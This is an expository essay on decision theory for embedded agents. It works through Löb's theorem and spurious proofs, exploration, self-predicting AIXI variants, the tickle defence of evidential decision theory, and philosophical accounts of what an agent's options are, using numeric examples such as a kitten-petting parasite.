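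An agent that reasons by proof doesn't need to divide by the probability of an act, but it can reach a false conclusion about the act it does not take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its very simple world, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches at length for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

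Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a formal system can prove that C would be true if C were provable, then the system can prove C. The agent's reasoning then goes wrong in five steps:

1. Suppose that C is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
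2. It therefore gets $5, which makes the first half of C true.
3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of C is true as well.
4. C is therefore true if it is provable. This argument uses only the two source codes, so the agent's formal system can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, C is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

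*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The conditional about the $10 is logically true because the agent never takes the $10, but it misstates what the agent would get by taking it. A longer search does not help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The example is slightly unfair, because finding a proof can only ever lead the agent to take the $5. A fairer test would use an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill the proof shows to be better. In this world that agent takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But one can replace the world with a more complicated program that provably behaves the same way. The straightforward proof then has to work through the complications, while the spurious proof can bypass them and hardly gets longer, so in a complicated enough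 world the agent finds the spurious proof first.

People who know they will take the $10 may have odd beliefs about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. These beliefs do no harm, since they still expect the $5 to be the worse choice. The agent is in the same position with the bills reversed, so it knows it will take the $5 and expects the $10 to be the worse choice.

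### Acting at random

Making an agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not solve the problem if the uncertainty is only about its hardware. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Going right has a positive probability, so the agent can condition on it. But its circuits are damaged in every case in which it goes right, so it expects going right to be a disaster and therefore goes left. The damage is a hidden state in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Under CDT, the agent would evaluate going right using the small prior probability of damage, but it would also need to know what happens when an undamaged agent goes right, and the model contains no such case.

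A better remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, often written ε. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. The agent can ensure this by taking a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. If it faces the five-and-ten problem often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 bill and learn that it is worth $10.

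In this way, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a matter of course. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens as a rare random act, or may see no point in punishing one, so stealing can benefit an applicant who does it only to explore. Stealing as a normal policy would make the applicant look untrustworthy.

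Newcomb's problem shows how exploration could change which choice an agent prefers. Suppose the predictor knows what the agent is inclined to do but cannot foresee its random acts. An agent inclined to take one box gets $1,000,000 each time it does so, and $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it randomly takes both. It learns that taking both yields $1,000 more and becomes inclined to do that. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. The agent now gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when it randomly takes only the opaque one, so it continues to learn that taking both yields more.

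Everything this agent has learned is correct for acts chosen at random. A random choice, like an intervention, breaks the link between the agent's inclination and its act, so the agent learns CDT's values from exploration. Schwarz's objection to evaluating muscle twitches applies here too. An act chosen by a coin and an act chosen by deliberation affect the world through different channels, even if the same hand picks up the same box, and a predictor or a copy may be connected with only one of them.

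### Learning agents that predict themselves

An agent could also learn to predict its own actions from experience, as it does everything else. Two papers from 2025 develop this idea starting from AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. AIXI feeds its actions as inputs into the programs it considers and assigns no probabilities to those actions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each of its hypotheses therefore predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will perceive. When the agent has the history h and considers the action a, the weight of hypothesis i is proportional to

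w_i ν_i(h, a),

where w_i is the hypothesis's initial weight and ν_i(h, a) is the probability it gives to that history followed by that action. Considering an action thus raises the weight of the hypotheses that expected it. Wyeth and Hutter recognise this as a kind of sequential action-evidential theory.

None of these hypotheses describes the agent correctly, because its choices are harder to compute than anything the hypotheses can generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether joint AIXI still learns to predict its percepts.

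The negative result concerns almost the simplest possible world, in which every percept repeats the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, none of which a program could generate, joint AIXI's distribution never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. By contrast, AIXI's distribution always gives that run at least some fixed positive probability, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses.

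The positive result requires a small change to Joint AIXI's distribution, which leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop producing output. Suppose the distribution is rescaled at every step so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1. Then, in any deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts keep coming. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

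It is also unclear how much the negative result matters in practice, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that misleads it. The positive result does not guarantee good choices, because it concerns only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. An agent that always took the $5 could satisfy it without ever learning what the $10 was worth.

In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter define another distribution, in which the weight of a hypothesis depends only on how well it has predicted the percepts, given the actions. The agent's actions are no longer evidence for or against any hypothesis. They describe this distribution as one in which EDT and CDT both get some weight, but both are judged by CDT's standards.

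*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes, which are laws that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's action can then be evidence about other agents, for example because they share a base model or have arrived at similar solutions to the same task. The prior favours universes that contain similar agents, since such universes have shorter descriptions.

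An agent's best response is the policy that does best given its beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and its correlation with others. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "subjective embedded equilibrium" for a game in which every agent plays a best response in this sense. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the true universe is among each agent's hypotheses. To satisfy this condition, they use reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent's hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself.

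An agent's predictions of its own actions can affect its choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. The agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only it cooperates, 5 if only it defects and 1 if both defect. It considers two universes equally likely. In universe A, the agent cooperates with probability 0.9 and the twin cooperates. In universe B, the agent cooperates with probability 0.1 and the twin defects. If the agent cooperates, the probability of universe A rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the agent defects, the probability falls to 0.1. A causal version of the agent updates its beliefs about universes only on percepts, and it has had none yet, so the probability stays at 0.5 for both acts. Everitt and colleagues' version of CDT also learns from past actions, but there are none before the first move.

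| Act | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 |
| Defect | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |

The evidential agent cooperates and the causal agent defects. The evidential agent's choice depends on how much its probability of cooperating differs between the universes. If that probability is p in universe A and 1 − p in universe B, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so the agent cooperates only if p is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. Levi could answer that the agent needs only the probabilities of the twin's act given its own, and could have started from those. But a learner has to derive those probabilities from something, and this agent derives them from predictions of its own actions.

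An agent that always chooses the act with the higher evidential value will cooperate with certainty in this example, so neither universe describes it correctly, and Meulemans and colleagues' convergence result does not apply. If the agent works this out and corrects its beliefs about itself, it assigns probability zero to defecting. Calculating the value of defecting then again requires dividing by zero, so the agent has no value to compare with 2.7.

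## What the agent observes, and when the two theories then agree

An act is evidence about a hidden state only if it adds to what the agent has already learned from its observations. If a blood test has shown that an agent has the parasite, petting a kitten is no further evidence of infection. A much less informative observation can also stop the act from being evidence, as long as it captures everything through which the parasite influences the choice.

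### The screening-off condition

Let o be everything the agent has observed before it acts, and suppose that o includes everything through which the hidden state s influences the action a. Given o, the hidden state then makes no further difference to the probability of the act:

P(a|s, o) = P(a|o).

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden state once the agent also takes its act into account:

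P(s|o, a) = P(s|o) P(a|s, o) / P(a|o).

The two probabilities of a are equal, so they cancel and leave P(s|o, a) = P(s|o). Statisticians then say that o screens off the act from the hidden state.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the two theories differ only in how they weight the hidden states. EDT uses P(s|o, a) and CDT uses P(s|o). These weights are now equal, so P(e|o, a) = P(e|o, do(a)), and the theories agree about every act that has a positive probability given o.

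So the theories can make different predictions only if some hidden state influences the act by a route missing from o, the agent's declared inputs. Alexei never faces such a disagreement, because his game can reach him only through the screen. A missed influence doesn't guarantee a disagreement, because it may concern something the agent doesn't care about or be too weak to change which act comes out best.

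Extra observations do not always bring the theories closer together. For Stern's character Muggsy, the choice to smoke becomes evidence about the cancer gene only once he knows that he is short. If he also notices how much he wants to smoke, and the smoking gene works only through that desire, his choice is again no further evidence about the cancer gene. For the theories to agree again, his observations have to include what links the smoking gene to his choice, and his height is not part of that link.

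### The parasite and the urge

Suppose a tenth of all agents have the parasite, which works by producing an urge to pet kittens. The urge occurs in 90% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones. Infected or not, an agent pets the kitten with probability 0.9 if it has the urge and 0.1 if it doesn't. Petting adds 1 to an agent's utility, and infection subtracts 10.

If the agent cannot observe the urge, it has only the overall rates to go on. An infected agent pets with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a healthy one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Therefore

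P(parasite|pet) = 0.1 × 0.82 / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.26) ≈ 0.26

P(parasite|not pet) = 0.1 × 0.18 / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.74) ≈ 0.03.

If the agent observes that it has the urge, the probability of infection is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3. Petting multiplies every term in this fraction by 0.9, and declining multiplies every term by 0.1, so the probability stays at 1/3 whatever the agent does.

| What the agent observes | P(parasite) if it pets | P(parasite) if it declines | EDT: pet / decline | CDT: pet / decline |
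|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.03 | −1.59 / −0.26 | 0 / −1 |
| The urge | 0.33 | 0.33 | −2.33 / −3.33 | −2.33 / −3.33 |
| No urge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 / −0.14 | 0.86 / −0.14 |

If the agent can't observe whether it has the urge, EDT recommends declining and CDT recommends petting. If it can, both recommend petting, whether or not it has the urge. Followers of EDT also do better when they can observe the urge. They always pet and average 0, while those who can't observe it decline and average −1, because a tenth of them are infected anyway.

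### Eells and the tickle defence

This is the "tickle defence" of EDT. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it with an example from the 1950s, in the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke, and they expected people who believed this to go on smoking. EDT seems to advise those people to stop. Its defenders reply that a smoker can feel the desire. Once she has counted it as evidence of the gene, acting on it gives her no further evidence, so EDT lets her smoke.

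Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the tickle as a variable on the path from the gene to smoking. He argues that followers of sophisticated versions of EDT hold confounders fixed, as a follower of CDT would, even if they don't describe it that way. He also maintains that this doesn't rescue EDT in cases where the best act is one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants. A defender of EDT can reply that the theory doesn't borrow its causal knowledge, because the smoker conditions on everything she has noticed and so doesn't have to identify the desire as a confounder. But she does have to notice the right thing, as Muggsy's case illustrates.

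Some common causes produce no feeling that an agent could recognise. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute for such a feeling, a proposition about its own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Eells's central assumption, that a common cause leads a rational person to act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best. If the agent knows its beliefs and desires, it already has whatever evidence the act could give it about the cause. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes a later statement by Eells that EDT gives correct prescriptions to a decision maker who suitably monitors his own deliberation.

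Eells had also assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defend EDT without this assumption and conclude that EDT's assumptions are not about the nature of causality. Arif Ahmed, who prefers EDT to CDT, uses the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) to work out what EDT recommends in common-cause problems such as the smoking case. Huttegger nevertheless lists him among the commentators who discuss the gaps and idealisations in Eells's version of the defence.

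### Incomplete introspection

Eells's argument requires that the cause act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent know what those are. The argument can fail if either premise is even slightly false.

Suppose the agent observes its urge, but the parasite also weakens self-control, so that infected agents give in to the urge 95% of the time and healthy ones 85%. Among agents who have the urge, the probability of infection is 0.36 for those who pet and 0.14 for those who decline. Under EDT, the expected value of petting is about −2.6 and that of declining is about −1.4, so the agent declines. The same difficulty would arise if the parasite bypassed the decision and moved the hand.

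Now suppose the parasite works only through the urge, but the agent's sense of its urge is wrong 10% of the time. If it seems to the agent that it has the urge, the probability of infection is 0.32 if it pets and 0.10 if it declines, and EDT again recommends declining. If it seems to the agent that it doesn't have the urge, the probabilities are 0.10 and about 0.015, a small enough difference for EDT to recommend petting. EDT recommends petting in both cases only if the agent's sense of its urge is right more than about 98% of the time.

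Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may not be able to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are, or may be influenced by something other than those beliefs and desires. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since the agent must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and treats how far anyone can follow them as a separate question. That is reasonable for comparing ideals, but an agent whose introspection is only 90% accurate still has to decide about the kitten, and the two theories still give it different advice.

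### Robots that do not know what they like

An urge may not count as an observation. In the standard model, observations come from the environment, whereas an urge arises inside the body. If the agent's boundary encloses the whole body, the parasite changes the agent from within, and the declared inputs don't include that change. If the boundary encloses only the part of the brain that makes the choice, the urge is an input. EDT recommends declining to pet under the first description and petting under the second, even though the physical events are the same.

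Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a machine for which the answer depends on its design rather than on where someone draws a line. He considers the classic smoking problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with a certain lesion are more likely to smoke, but if they follow EDT and EDT advises against smoking, none of them will smoke. The parasite problem above has the same difficulty. A follower of EDT always declines to pet if it can't observe its urge and always pets if it can, so it never pets with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Those figures could describe a population that chooses in some other way, but the agent would need a reason to apply them to itself.

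Demski therefore imagines robots in which one module holds beliefs and another calculates the value of each act. The calculating module uses the robot's utility function, but the belief module can observe neither that function nor the calculation. Half the robots love smoking and gain 10 utility from it. The others lose 1 because smoking costs money. Every robot loses 100 if it is destroyed, and a hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. The robots know all this, but none of them knows which type it is. They also smoke at random with some very small probability, so smoking is always possible.

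Under CDT the smoke-lovers smoke. Under EDT they can't all smoke, because smoking would then be strong evidence that the hunter is coming. They also can't smoke only at random, because smoking would then be no evidence of that, and they would choose to smoke. Calculations in the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* put their rate in between, at one and a half times that of the other robots, which smoke only at random. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of destruction from 0.5 to 0.6, and the expected loss of 10 exactly cancels the pleasure. In practice the smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, but the hunter still destroys them.

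Huttegger argues that an agent guided by a decision theory must have access to the inputs the theory needs, including its own utilities. The robots meet this requirement in one sense, since their utilities enter the calculation, but they cannot use those utilities as evidence. This suggests that the urge counts as an observation if the part of the agent that estimates the probability of infection can take it into account, whether it is inside or outside the agent's body. Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but considers them a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a reasonable model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values.

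He draws a tentative argument for CDT from the example. If an agent could condition on all the inputs to its decision, the theories would agree. If it can't, CDT makes up for the missing inputs by ignoring the correlations they would have screened off. This works in the parasite case, where an agent that follows CDT pets the kitten whether or not it can observe the urge.

The argument does not hold in general. Johannes Treutlein, in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, changes the payoffs so that a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it afterwards and −90 if it survives. The other robots get −100 from smoking, and every robot gets 0 from not smoking. The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that knew its type would smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and doesn't know its type does not treat its choice as evidence of that type. It gives each type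 a probability of 0.5, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. If it follows EDT instead, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke, so smoking would mean that it is one and is worth 10, and it smokes.

Treutlein blames a mismatch in the calculation, in which a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other type but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. Another commenter defends CDT with the story of a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone in a mostly evil society who doesn't know whether they are good or evil should leave the sword alone. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and so learn that it was safe, but the robots have no such feelings. The defence therefore depends on the agent having no tickle.

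### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Eells did not make clear how an agent knows its beliefs and desires. Jeffrey held that the relevant beliefs and desires are those the agent has at the end of deliberation, but deliberation changes them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that becomes more confident that it will take one box also becomes more confident that the box contains the million, which may change how it values its options.

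The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this process and found that it doesn't always lead a follower of EDT to take both boxes. In his model, the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises while EDT favours that act and falls while EDT favours taking one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT favours one box if P(million|one box) exceeds P(million|both boxes) by more than 0.001, and both boxes if the difference is smaller. Skyrms assumed that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of its choice, because by then it knows its own attitudes.

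An agent that starts undecided has a large gap, so it moves towards one box. As it approaches certainty, the gap shrinks to 0.001, at which point the two acts have equal value. If the agent became any more certain of taking one box, EDT would favour taking both, and the agent would become less certain again. It therefore stays nearly sure of taking one box, but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that is already close to certain of taking both boxes becomes fully certain of it.

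Huttegger objects that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon. When the acts have equal value, the choice is still correlated with the million, so the agent may have more to learn about itself. He assumes instead that the correlation weakens throughout deliberation, however certain or uncertain the agent is, and doesn't return once it has disappeared. The agent may still move towards taking one box at first. But the correlation keeps weakening when the acts have equal value, so EDT then favours taking both boxes, and the agent ends up certain of doing so. The result doesn't depend on the exact speeds of these changes, as long as nothing else influences the process.

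The result depends on the gap closing, which EDT doesn't guarantee. Huttegger grants this. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing information, and the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can learn by reflection. He points out that the gap doesn't have to close completely for the agent to favour taking both boxes. With the usual payoffs, however, it has to fall below 0.001. If the predictor can use evidence unavailable to the agent to predict the choice correctly 51% of the time, the gap stays at 0.02 and EDT still favours taking one box.

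Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. He argues that the two theories conflict only for agents who believe they lack integrity, because they expect hidden factors to influence what they do. Followers of CDT can also believe this about themselves. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he suggests that they may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons, since they don't believe that only their own reasons determine the choice. An embedded agent has grounds to expect hidden factors, because its decisions are physical events whose causes it can't fully inspect, so conflict between the theories may be normal for it.

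### Taking both boxes

The tickle defence is therefore a problem for anyone who likes EDT because it recommends taking one box. Suppose that the predictor read a disposition in the agent's brain, and that the agent now knows which one. If the disposition was the only link between the choice and the prediction, the probability of the million is the same for both acts. EDT then favours taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, for the same reason that it allows the agent to pet the kitten.

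A follower of EDT would foresee this and avoid learning its disposition, just as it avoids looking into the opaque box. On the figures of Everitt and colleagues, it should pay up to $489,000 to remain ignorant, because it expects $990,000 from taking one box but would average $501,000 by taking both once it knew. In the parasite problem, EDT recommends giving up as much as about 0.26 units of utility to find out about the urge, because the agent expects 0 if it can observe the urge and −0.26 if it can't.

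An agent can also know its initial inclination without knowing everything the predictor used. Two agents may both begin inclined to take one box, and one may then talk itself into taking both. A predictor who had followed their reasoning to the end would have left that agent's box empty. For these agents, the initial inclination does not screen off the choice from the prediction, and taking one box is still evidence that the box contains the million. A follower of EDT can therefore consistently pet the kitten and take one box if, before choosing, it can notice the parasite's influence on its choice but cannot discover everything the predictor knew.

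## Which physical event counts as the action

When an agent pets a kitten, it makes a decision, a signal travels down a nerve, a hand moves, and the kitten starts to purr. These events usually occur together, so it rarely matters which one a theorist calls the action. But an injury or a parasite can make some of them occur without the others, and then the theorist's choice can change what a decision theory recommends. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract on what makes something an option, observes that theorists of choice normally start from a well-defined set of options and seldom examine where it comes from.

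### The signal and the hand

Suppose the agent has observed its urge to pet and so gives infection a probability of 1/3, with the same payoffs as before (1 for petting, −10 for infection). Suppose also that the signal always moves the hand, and that if an infected agent sends no signal, the parasite moves its hand anyway with probability 0.3. The agent thinks it is equally likely to send the signal or not, and given the urge, infection doesn't affect whether it sends the signal.

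If the action is the hand's movement, EDT conditions on whether the hand moves. An infected agent's hand moves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and a healthy agent's with probability 0.5. Therefore

P(parasite|hand moves) = (1/3 × 0.65) / (1/3 × 0.65 + 2/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.394

P(parasite|hand still) = (1/3 × 0.35) / (1/3 × 0.35 + 2/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.259.

Petting is worth 1 − 3.94 = −2.94 and not petting is worth −2.59, so the agent refrains.

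If the action is the signal, sending it is no further evidence of infection, because the urge screens it off. Sending the signal is worth 1 − 10/3 ≈ −2.33. If the agent doesn't send it, the hand still moves with probability 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. Not sending is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 − 10/3 ≈ −3.23, so the agent sends the signal.

Under CDT, the probability of infection stays at 1/3 whichever event is intervened on. Moving the hand is then worth −2.33 and holding it still is worth −3.33. The values for the signal are the same as under EDT.

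| What counts as the action | EDT: pet / refrain | CDT: pet / refrain |
|---|---|---|
| The hand's movement | −2.94 / −2.59 | −2.33 / −3.33 |
| The nerve signal | −2.33 / −3.23 | −2.33 / −3.23 |

An agent that wants its hand to stay still can only withhold the signal, and agents that do so average −3.23. For nine in ten of them, the hand stays still, and those agents average −2.59. The other tenth are all infected. Their hands move anyway, and they get −9 each. EDT leaves this tenth out when it calculates the value of a still hand.

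The reversal also depends on how the agent predicts its own choice. If it gives probability q to sending the signal, then

P(parasite|hand moves) = (0.3 + 0.7q) / (0.3 + 2.7q),

while a still hand is worth −2.59 whatever q is. EDT favours petting if q is above about 0.71 and refraining if it is below. At 0.9, the rate at which agents with the urge petted in the earlier example, EDT recommends petting under both descriptions. An agent that is nearly sure it won't send the signal can explain a moving hand only by the parasite, so it values petting at close to −9 and has even more reason to refrain. When the action is the signal, q makes no difference.

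### Propositions the agent can make true

Jeffrey counted agents and their acts as part of nature, and so treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. He defined an act as a proposition the agent can make true if it pleases. Every stage fits this definition, since a healthy agent can make it true that it sends the signal, that its hand moves and that the kitten purrs. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also quotes a narrower version, on which an option is roughly a sentence that "the agent can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". An agent that withholds the signal is only 90% sure that its hand will stay still, so the hand staying still does not meet this condition.

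Hedden's example of Jane, a hiker who has come to a raging creek, shows why it matters whether an agent is certain that she can do something. Jane is in fact able to ford the creek, and this has a higher expected utility than anything else she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can get across. If fording the creek is one of her options, its value is an average over only the cases in which she succeeds. The probability that she tries and fails, given that she fords the creek, is zero, so the danger of failing doesn't affect the calculation.

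*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which Schwarz gives some small probability to his muscles having just stopped working, or to his being a brain in a vat with no arms. If raising his arms were an option, his wish not to be paralysed would count in favour of it, because raising them would rule out both possibilities. But that wish is plainly no reason to raise his arms. Schwarz argues that CDT has the same fault, since supposing that he raised his arms involves supposing that they work. An intervention in Pearl's sense could lift a paralysed arm from outside, but then its owner would not have raised it.

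Lewis's 1981 definition is stricter. The options form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each possible situation. The agent can make any one of them true at will, but cannot make anything more specific true. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that someone who can raise his hand can also make it true that he raises his hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific, so merely raising his hand is not an option. The same argument applies to every other fact outside his control, so all his options entail all such facts and no longer form a partition. In the kitten example, an infected agent's options would entail that it was infected, which it doesn't know.

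Schwarz suggested that an agent's options must not entail any fact that the agent can neither control nor be certain of. He later decided that a restriction of this kind was too weak. In *What are our options? (again)*, he imagines Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. The restriction rules out the option of turning on the light by pressing the button. But it still allows the odd option of pressing the button if and only if it is a light switch, since Bob can make that true by pressing it.

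### Decisions and movements

Hedden sets three conditions on an option. The agent must be able to carry it out, the agent must believe that it can, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. He supports the last condition with the example of Jane, who can ford her creek, and Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires but can't ford hers. If only Jane had the option of fording, two people in the same state of mind ought to do different things, and neither could tell which she ought to do. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the risk of failing counts against that decision.

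He also argues that this gives better advice when the decision itself has bad consequences. Suppose a churchgoer would rather stay at home tomorrow, but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares those who forget or oversleep. If he thinks his absence would probably be due to a faulty alarm clock, staying at home looks attractive, but deciding to stay at home does not.

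CDT's advice can also reverse in this case, depending on which event counts as the action. Intervening on staying at home doesn't change the probability that he decided to skip church, so CDT favours staying at home. Intervening on the decision to skip church causes the punishment, so CDT favours going. CDT's advice was stable in the kitten example because the signal affected what the agent cared about only through the hand.

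Koon (2020) replies in *Options Must Be External* that the outside world can prevent decisions as well as movements. In his example, a man with savings can invest them, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, but a guardian angel will alter his brain if he is about to decide to jump. He therefore can't decide to jump, although his state of mind may be exactly like that of someone without an angel.

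Koon's general argument is that any agent could have a mental duplicate who is killed an instant later by a bus or a bolt of lightning. Deciding takes time, so the duplicate cannot decide anything and has no options. If agents in the same state of mind must have the same options, then no agent has any. Koon keeps the condition that agents must be able to carry out their options and rejects the condition that mental duplicates must have the same ones. Hedden had responded to similar cases by saying that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent whom a demon is waiting to stop. Koon finds this too lenient, because the man with the angel can still be at fault for buying lottery tickets when he could have invested.

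Trying may be an inner act that is immune to failure. Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. Their claim doesn't save Hedden's third condition, because Koon's duplicate dies before she can try anything.

Koon sees no remaining reason to restrict options to decisions. Koon proposes instead that an option specifies what the agent does over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under its conscious control. This produces a vast number of options, but Koon thinks a detailed list of decisions would be just as long. Agents may also know more about which simple movements they can make than about which decisions they can make.

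The proposal does not remove the reversal in the kitten example. An agent doesn't have the option of holding its hand still if the parasite is about to move it. Other agents do have that option, but no agent knows which group it is in. Conditioning on a still hand gives them the misleading figure of −2.59. Koon mentions but does not resolve a related difficulty, about a person who can walk a tightrope across a canyon but isn't certain that she can.

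### Labels for motor commands

Schwarz thinks Hedden is on the right track but that ordinary descriptions of decisions are inadequate. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls which of thousands of slightly different positions his joints take, and he has reasons for the one he adopts. "Deciding to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these positions, and a description that did would mention angles he doesn't know. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have decided at all.

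In Jeffrey's second account of options, designed for such cases, choosing means adopting a set of probabilities. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz objects that the robot needs some way to work out these numbers, and to revise them to 0.5 each if it learns that the floor may be slippery.

Schwarz's solution generalises a common practice in artificial intelligence. The robot's motor command for moving left is an electrical signal, L. The robot's probability function contains a corresponding label, L\*, which describes neither the signal nor the movement. If deliberation selects L\*, the robot becomes certain of L\*, and a reliable mechanism sends L. By observing what happens next, the robot learns how likely it is to move left given L\*, and under what conditions. Schwarz proposes that all rational choice works this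 way, with a label for each internal state that can control the agent's behaviour. For simplicity, he ignores the hierarchy of systems that control human limbs.

In the kitten example, the labels correspond to sending the signal and withholding it, so they can represent all the agent's options without implying anything about its hand or its health.

### An agent that is paralysed without knowing it

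Suppose an injury cut the nerve to an agent's hand overnight. The agent has no parasite and does not suspect the injury, and petting the kitten in front of it would be worth 1. The accounts differ about what the agent can choose.

| Account | The agent's options | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | Sending or withholding the signal; moving the hand is not an option | Send the signal, if the signal is the act under evaluation |
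| Lewis | Sending or withholding the signal, each combined with a still hand | Indifferent, because both are worth 0 |
| Hedden | Deciding to pet or deciding not to | Decide to pet |
| Koon | Only combinations of movements in which the hand stays still | None of the options is petting |
| Schwarz | The labels it had before the injury | Select the label it associates with petting |

Lewis's definition, taken literally, makes the options depend on the injury, which the agent doesn't know about. Koon's account avoids recommending an impossible movement, but it gives no grounds for criticizing the agent for not bothering to try. Koon concedes that someone who passes up what looks like the best option sometimes escapes criticism because the option was never available, and suggests that an account of blame that doesn't depend on ability might make this less of a problem.

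Hedden and Schwarz both give sensible advice until the agent discovers the injury. Hedden uses, as one example, the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything they don't believe they would fail to do. On that view, an agent that knows about its injury can no longer decide to pet the kitten. Schwarz's agent keeps the label as an option but now gives movement a low probability if it selects that label. This fits a patient who still sends the command occasionally to find out whether the nerve has healed.

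### Dependence on deliberation

It follows from Schwarz's account of ability that an event is not an output if it would be the same however the agent's deliberation turned out. A person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever he wants, but a hiker who reaches a junction turns left or right according to his beliefs and desires. On Schwarz's account, a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and the agent can do whatever an available decision would bring about. Schwarz includes the decision as an intermediate step because, if an agent could do whatever some change in its state of mind would bring about, believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be something a person could do.

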